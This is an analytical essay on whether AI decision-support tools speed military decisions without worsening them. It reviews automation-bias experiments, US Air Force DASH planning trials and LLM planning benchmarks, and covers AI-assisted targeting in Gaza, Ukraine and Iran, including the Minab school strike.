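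Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These percentages are based on all such rounds, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, but people could follow wrong advice only in the roughly half where the AI was wrong. The researchers' regression used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. It estimated that cadets followed wrong advice in 8.3 per cent of those rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent. These rates are about twice as high mainly because the same errors are divided by about half as many rounds.

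The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. The paper describes the test as limited to advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but its total of 516 rounds seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, which would give about 524 rounds, close to the paper's total. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected right advice.

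The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, and the AI was wrong half the time, 100 rounds would divide up like this:

| Per 100 easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, wrong advice | 38 | 26 |
| Of these, gave in to the advice | 4 | 9 |
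| Wrong first answer, right advice | 12 | 24 |
| Of these, refused the correction | 6 | 19 |

On this estimate, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. When their own answer was wrong and the advice was right, cadets rejected the advice half the time, and civilians about four-fifths of the time. These numbers are only approximate, because people were probably less accurate with a 10-second limit than in untimed practice. They suggest that cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, a difference that the published percentages would not show.

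The paper suggests that military training and teaching about AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. Its regression gives the idea little support, since neither background in AI nor practice score reliably predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They were volunteers from a single course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

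Cadets seemed to show good judgement in one respect. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Designers hope officers will ask how well a tool has performed before relying on it, although the cadets had only a one-sentence description to go on.

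Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time pressure, because the rounds with less time also had harder pictures. The West Point error count also left out the 7-second rounds.

### When there is nothing left to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a simulated drone campaign, in which participants were reminded that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

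The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. This happened because most first answers were right and the robot disagreed at random, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. In the online experiment, people reversed about as often for a plain machine that displayed text as for a talking humanoid.

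These results probably arose because participants had no way to check their answers. At West Point, a doubtful cadet could look at the wings again, but here the symbol had gone and participants had only a weak memory of it. Those who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. Time pressure can't explain the results, because the last picture stayed on the screen for as long as participants wanted.

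In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Given that belief, they had good reason to follow its advice. The belief itself was a mistake, because the robot had described itself as fallible and had never shown any skill, but participants received no feedback that could have corrected it.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and they did not recruit soldiers. The comparison with West Point is still relevant to the argument about time, because an officer with ten extra minutes but no second sensor, no phone line to the unit that made the sighting and no access to the raw video would be in much the same position as these participants.

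### Military personnel who preferred a human source

The strongest evidence against general deference to machines comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting to run two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest when the expected harm to civilians was high. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

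More detailed information removed the difference between the two sources. The abstract describes this as a gain because explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But approving more of a machine's recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound, and an explanation can make a bad one persuasive. The experiments also compared willingness to approve strikes, not whether people rejected advice they should have followed. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

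An Australian project produced similar evidence by putting participants through realistic simulations in which they had to decide whether to use lethal force. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* concludes that people working with an AI tool may sometimes give its data no weight, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume.

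In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at that college and its naval counterpart, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI systems used in a large war. The systems varied at random in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths and regulation. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when people kept some control, and when international rules governed it.

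Lushenko sees his survey of senior officers as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. It shows that these officers hold sensible opinions about AI. But he told them how precise each system was and how many civilians would die, which a commander never knows for certain in advance. People's opinions also don't reliably predict what they do with advice.

In a small field study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, which was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose from five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from the deaths of 6 million soldiers and no civilians to the deaths of 4 million civilians and no soldiers. Afterwards, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing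 the civilians.

Thirty of the 62 moved towards that advice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (49 per cent) as for the human (48 per cent). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Yet cadets with the robot often said they distrusted it on moral questions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

The study had no group without advice, and every cadet got the two recommendations in the same order, so some may have changed their minds on reflection. The dilemma also has no agreed answer to measure bias against. Even so, the study gives reason for caution about least-worst decisions, where a commander has no fact to check and may be easier to sway than when identifying an aircraft.

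### Hurry and advice together

The drift-diffusion model gives a reason to expect hurried people to lean harder on advice. Advice can be treated as a head start for the operator's running total of evidence. If the head start is b, positive when the advice is right and negative when it is wrong, then

accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + b)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

where a is the threshold, v the evidence rate and s the noise. The table sets v and s to 1 and gives the advice a weight of 0.25.

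| Operator | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (a = 1.5) | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Hurried (a = 0.5) | 73% | 90% | 46% |

Machine advice largely determines what hurried operators decide, but it barely affects careful operators, who collect enough evidence to outweigh it. In the last seconds, an air-defence crew could gain a great deal from a reliable aid but would do worse than chance with a misleading one.

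Few researchers have tested this prediction directly. Swaroop et al. (2023) observed that earlier studies had linked AI recommendations to faster but possibly less accurate answers, but had not put participants under explicit time pressure. They considered it still an open question how people in a hurry respond to AI help.

The most relevant test with experts comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they had a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct evaluation. Time pressure made this effect more severe but not more frequent. The model would also predict more frequent errors, but with only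 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

Experiments with an AI assistant that helps people solve puzzles had similar results. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one with 485 participants, half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their overall accuracy, and they still relied heavily on the assistant. In another experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, while the others rejected it 20 per cent of the time.

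There is some evidence that time pressure makes wrong advice more harmful, but not that it makes people follow such advice much more often. The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect than time pressure did. This is a problem for targeting, where analysts may never get feedback on whether the person they identified was a fighter.

Military research on language models has mostly examined what the models choose, rather than whether people follow their advice. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran three models, all now superseded, through 90 simulated crises and found that each sometimes chose civilian targets. No officers took part, so the study can't show how many of those choices a commander would have approved.

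### From ten aircraft to a night of targets

In most of these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Officers who use targeting software usually see the machine's candidate first, so they have no earlier answer to defend and may never form their own. The experiments could therefore understate how much officers defer to the machine.

Participants may check a machine's advice less carefully in an experiment than they would if real lives depended on it. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the machine when the expected harm to civilians was high. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) similarly reports that pressure to perform well can improve decisions made with AI help. But pressure can also come from fear of blame, and an officer who expects an inquiry may find it safer to agree with the system.

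The number of decisions also matters. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, hardly long enough to tire anyone. Suppose an officer reviews 300 recommendations in a night and 15 of them, or 5 per cent, are wrong. The officer would approve about one of the 15 at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, about three at the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent, and about nine at the rate at which people gave in to Holbrook's robot in the laboratory.

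Even the lowest of these estimates may be too optimistic. The cadets' AI was wrong about half the time, but this officer's software is right 19 times out of 20. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies, the officer will check its advice less carefully than the cadets did, and probably less carefully still at four in the morning.

The participants also had no orders to meet a quota or trust the aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if, under standard procedures, soldiers must rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from an individual's bias. Testing that would require whole teams, with a superior who sets the pace.

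The aircraft experiments also could not detect errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the AI did not flag it. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to make such errors. To measure them, researchers would have to keep officers at a screen for hours and let an occasional real target pass without an alert. They would also need a second group to watch the same video without the software, to show how many of those targets people would notice on their own.

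## Whether AI planning tools are faster without being worse

In experiments on machine advice, researchers set the machine's error rate in advance, but a headquarters has to find out how often its software is wrong. This is harder for plans than for identifying aircraft in pictures, because plans have no single right answer. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials comparing planning software with its own personnel. The trials leave little doubt that software produces options much faster than people do, but the evidence on quality is more limited, and most of it comes from the organisation that ran the trials.

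### The Air Force trials

The trials are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, programmers have about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for part of the command and control process, with advice from battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A larger version in 2026, MASH, combined several parts of the process.

| Trial | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Quality reported |
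|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Deciding what could be done about a target | No figure | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About as accurate as people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Building courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
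| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint air and space operations | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In the first trial, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Practice may therefore explain some of the sevenfold gain reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

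The second trial's task is complicated because one strike may need weapons on two different aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, as a battle manager explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines answered in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as human teams, and were about as accurate.

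Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said some of the AI's plans were not viable and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Spotting such mistakes takes experience. Only about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

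Officers also gave different figures for speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Claude's figures work out at 400 times as many options per minute. That ratio is a poor guide to how much sooner a commander could act, because a staff that needs one good plan gains little from having ten.

In the third trial, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to produce courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, including planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship that was adrift. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published the comparison of 97 per cent with 48 per cent.

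### What the 97 per cent measured

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that a plan counted as viable and tactically valid if it could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan could pass this feasibility test and still lose more aircraft or kill more civilians than another plan would.

The Air Force scored the plans itself and announced the result without giving the number of plans or judges, or saying whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Those details matter because qualified planners often disagree. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four of them judged whether AI-written planning documents met certain requirements, and they split evenly on 26 of 190 decisions.

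The comparison also set the best of seven teams' tools against typical human performance. Even when several tools are equally good, one will come top by luck. If each of the seven had an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91 per cent. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if all seven tools were really at the human level of 48 per cent, the highest score would average only about 63 per cent. A fairer test would try the winning tool on new problems or compare it with the best human crew.

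Ohlund himself offered caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained all of it.

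The company with the winning tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's time of under a minute excludes that preparation. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. This made the trial a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described two months after the second trial.

None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan. Still, officers in a real crisis may well face unfamiliar problems with too much to read, and software that retains every page would help them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation. A crew that received a plan in one minute and spent ten more checking and improving it would finish in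 11 minutes, well under the 19 that people needed alone.

### The 2026 trials

MASH linked tools from different companies. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how one tool suggested actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. This is a harder test because errors can accumulate. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

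The figures for MASH in the table come from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work without it a week earlier. The team had a week of practice in between. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way but early trends showed a significant acceleration.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and described it in September. Its software measured crews' performance as they worked, with and without the companies' tools, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, but the article gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund said future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more like real command decisions, but harder to score as simply viable or not.

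None of the published figures shows whether commanders made better choices. The second trial compared crews with and without the tools, but its headline results describe the machines' recommendations. To measure the effect on command, the Air Force would have to score the commander's final plan, preferably after playing it out against a live opponent. Discussing the US Army's experiments with generative AI, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls the technology's true impact on human cognition and decision-making "unexplored".

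### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 supporting staff and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

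Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, mostly without naming them, and watched one exercise. The report does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell. It is also unclear whether the two headcounts cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and sensors and communications had improved over two decades, so Maven may not account for all of the improvement.

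The corps' exercise covered everything from finding targets to firing live rounds at them, but unlike in a war, no civilians were at risk and no enemy was trying to deceive or kill the staff. The comparison is good evidence that Maven removes a great deal of manual work. Neither the comparison nor Maven's use in the war with Iran has shown that 20 people would check targets as carefully as 2,000.

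Army leaders want to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### When the data are missing

The air tasking cycle gives a better idea of where the time goes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software for four of its stages:

| Stage | What the software would do |
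|---|---|
| Listing targets | Keep one current list that every command can see |
| Choosing weapons | Gather facts about weapons, aircraft and crews, while experienced planners still choose |
| Allocating aircraft | Draw up a schedule, much as delivery companies do for parcels |
| Writing orders | Produce the documents almost automatically for people to approve |

The main gain would be flexibility. If a commander added a target after the list was final, software could work out the changes to the rest of the schedule and show planners which missions they would have to give up.

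Delivery companies already run software of this kind, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the programming is the easier part. The main obstacle is that headquarters lacks current data about its own forces. In their example, a target needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft that can each carry two missiles. But the pilots may not be qualified to use that missile, and the record of their qualifications may exist only at the squadron, so someone has to contact the squadron and ask.

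More computing power can't supply a fact that nobody has entered. If a plan depends on 20 separate facts, each with a 98 per cent chance of being current, all 20 will be current only about two-thirds of the time. The DASH programmers had a similar problem. Several struggled to combine the Air Force's different sources of data, and the winning tool in the third trial benefited from having clean data from the start.

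The people who hold the data are reluctant to share it because they worry that others will misunderstand it or find mistakes in it. A Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little progress since then on everyday information such as ammunition stocks and pilots' qualifications. Fixing these data problems would help even a staff that doesn't use AI.

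### What language models leave out

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a study from the US Army's research laboratory, was an early test of language models as planners. Versions of GPT-4 planned an attack across a river in a modified StarCraft II, a computer strategy game. The system produced plans within seconds, and a person could then correct them in plain English. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert.

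The difference in casualties was larger than that small gap in scores suggests. The score gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed still earned a net 10 points. The model's plans lost more friendly units than the expert did, perhaps because the model gave each unit a single order at the start while the expert directed the units throughout. The simulated enemy mostly held fixed positions, which made it easier to plan against than a real one.

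In *MA-Bench*, a broader test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 20 newer models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Another language model graded the answers against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

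The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 per cent when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer something no document stated. The models did worst, at 31 per cent, on identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding. Having them reason for longer made no consistent difference.

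About six in ten of the failures were omissions. In one case, the source documents named seven partner governments, and the model cited the right table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". A reviewer can read such a document in full without finding a false sentence, and will notice the omission only if they know the source material, which the tool was supposed to save them from reading. The models also made about four errors per document that were not omissions, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

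These scores can't show whether the models are worse than a human staff, because no staff wrote a mission analysis for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say writing one would take a planning team a week or more. A 3,000-word limit also lowered the models' scores.

Some evidence from the field suggests that AI can help a staff meet its deadlines. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that they used AI to produce three complete orders at a combat training centre, each in about 23 hours. This left subordinate units the two-thirds of the planning time that Army practice reserves for them. This is the staff's own account, but it shows that the time saved by faster planning can go to the people who have to carry out the plan.

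### Three hundred options for one problem

The 6,000 solutions in the second DASH trial come to about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to review all 300. In practice, the software ranks the solutions and the officer considers the first few, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options.

A ranking can push bad plans to the top. Suppose 90 of the 300 options are unworkable because they lack escort aircraft, a requirement the software doesn't account for. Because they use fewer aircraft, they will tend to score higher than the sound plans. If the sound plans average 50 points and the unworkable ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, about eight of the top ten plans the officer sees will be unworkable, even though 70 per cent of all the options are valid. Producing more options with the same software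 would not help, because it would still not account for the escorts.

A wide search can also find options people would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second trial, told DefenseScoop that when he needs a closer look at something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Officers benefit only if they see different kinds of options, and a list filled with ten versions of the same air strike would leave no room for the satellite.

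*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that software could generate and assess options for a ground battle during the fighting. It left for later research how to group the results and how the commander should interact with the system.

Ohlund wants the machines to give the right commander a high-quality "menu of decisions". Somebody still has to question those options, and War on the Rocks describes this as the officer's new job, in place of building the analysis. This may be harder than it sounds, because officers who receive a finished plan have to find its weak assumptions from scratch, while those who drew up the plan themselves usually remember which assumptions worried them. A well-written plan also makes weak assumptions harder to see.

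## What was done with the time saved in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

A planning trial ends when the plan is finished, so it can't show what a commander would do with the hours saved. The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran give a partial answer. In Gaza and Iran, most of the reporting suggests that commanders used faster targeting mainly to strike more. In Ukraine, the enemy left commanders less choice about how to use the time. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officers and officials, and the armed forces involved deny important parts of it or refuse to discuss them.

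### Gaza

Israel's forces had two AI systems for finding targets when the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza a machine had produced 100 targets a day, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year there.

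The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The military had estimated from a sample of several hundred names that about one in ten was wrong. One officer described constant pressure from superiors to bring more targets.

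One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 50 officers, working 12 hours a day, about two months. The war lasted far longer than that, although two months is a long time at the start of a war, and most of the people on the list were not going to attack anyone within the hour. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking that each person was male would have removed only the women among them.

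The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts were required to examine each target independently. Records of how long analysts spent on each case would help show whether they did so, but the military has not published any.

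In December 2024 the Washington Post blamed the levels of confidence that commanders accepted before acting on the machines' output. A system like Lavender gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which people are marked as militants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict cut-off marks 6,000 people, of whom 5 per cent are not militants, and a looser one marks 12,000, of whom 25 per cent are not. Loosening the cut-off doubles the number of targets and raises the number of wrong ones from 300 to 3,000, with no change to the software. One of Abraham's sources similarly said that the number of names depended on where officers set the cut-off.

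On both accounts, commanders made the important choices. That also fits the Israeli experiments that found no automation bias, because an officer who is sceptical of the machine may still approve its output in 20 seconds if superiors have told him to treat it as good enough. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli military used the time Lavender saved to attack more people, and used very little of it for checking.

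### Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield. Volunteers built the first versions, and the defence ministry later took it over. It combines sightings from drones, satellites, sensors and people on the ground. Without such a map, a drone crew that spots a Russian gun has to report it to a headquarters, which passes the report to an artillery unit in range. With Delta, the headquarters and the artillery can see the gun at the same time, so most of the time saved comes from removing relays rather than from faster thinking.

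The time pressure comes largely from the fighting itself. Russian guns and launchers move soon after firing, and Russian drones hunt the Ukrainian crews who fire back. Ukrainian commanders who spent the saved minutes deliberating would often lose the target and might lose the crew.

Targets are also easier to check in some of these cases, because it is easier to tell that a howitzer firing from a field is a military target than that a man at home in Gaza is one. Ukraine does have its own pressure to strike more, since drone units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for equipment. Units must submit video to get the points, which gives commanders a record of what a crew hit, but too late to prevent a mistake.

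### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The fullest account of the preparations is a Bloomberg investigation that also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that this order left less time to finalise targets.

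Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data, was central to the preparations for the attack on Iran. Staff at US Central Command used it for the work between the first intelligence reports and the final reviews. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. This time, they did much of that work in several minutes.

Reports differ on how much of this work the language model Claude did. The Decoder, in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude had the smaller job of scanning and summarising documents, and that Maven is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Central Command already had a list of fixed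 sites in Iran that analysts had compiled over decades. A language model could have helped rank sites from that list without finding any of them.

The clearest claim about how the saved time was used comes from Palantir, which makes Maven. *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, in International Business Times, reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said AI had let American forces accomplish more than twice as much per day of strikes with significantly fewer analysts. He was promoting a product and gave no exact figures. But if a force strikes twice as many targets with a third fewer analysts, it has a third as much analyst time for each strike, though software may do some of the work analysts used to do. By Sankar's account, the force used its savings to make more strikes with a smaller staff, which he presented as a success.

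The Pentagon also measured the war's progress mainly in figures, such as 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's summary of an Atlantic article. Outsiders learn that a target was wrong mostly when many people die there, and a strike on an empty warehouse mistaken for a depot may be counted as a success.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 teachers. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

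The two-storey school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to the Greek site sofokleous10.gr (2026), citing a CNN investigation. Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A satellite image from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows dozens of people apparently playing in the yard.

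An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, a 1980s database that planners still treat as the authoritative record of targets and of sites they must not strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, people reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. A replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule.

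The same article cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls were already there. The age of the imagery may therefore explain less than it seems to, unless the military's pictures of this site were older or poorer than the commercial ones. Albergotti's alternative explanation is that reviewers who don't compare old images with new ones have little reason to question a familiar label.

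This part of the failure developed over about nine years and had nothing to do with AI or a shortage of minutes. The problem was also known. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update the most important of several thousand outdated targets there. A government that decides on war with Iran only a few weeks ahead can't expect its staff to update the targets there in time.

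### What the hurry changed

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's findings, reports that analysts updating the Iranian target list started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones like the school until later. This order makes sense if the aim is to hit as much as possible, because a launcher's location goes out of date within hours. But fixed buildings are also the easiest targets to postpone. Central Command could have delayed strikes on every site with an old record until the second day or the second week, though it would have lost some surprise and risked whatever the Guards' navy did in the meantime.

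CNN's sources said the software used to develop targets contained warnings that the information on some sites was years old and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. In the rush to supply targets, senior commanders disregarded the warnings and approved the sites. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If the warnings already existed, staff did not need to assume that the software would provide them. The warnings may have appeared in one system, where a few senior officers dismissed them, while staff later in the process worked in Maven and took the absence of warnings there as a good sign. An old record approved in one system may also have looked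 freshly checked in the next. The full inquiry could show which of these happened.

American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which officials review disagreements about a site and any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether the command used this procedure.

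By then, Hegseth had cut the number of Pentagon staff who specialise in protecting civilians by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. If a team had 20 ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could spend a combined two hours on each target, but one person could spend only 12 minutes. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about this site, though mapping the civilians around a target is part of such a team's job.

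The United States created most of this pressure itself by choosing when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, contrasted the opening of a war of choice with an emergency in which forces respond to an attack without time to plan. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she said in comments reported by The Free Press Journal.

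A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* in The Straits Times. Bloomberg's accounts describe a naval facility and do not mention a commander. Such intelligence would have given planners a real deadline, because a commander may leave at any moment, but it would not have stopped anyone from checking weeks earlier what the building was.

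### What AI caused and what it failed to catch

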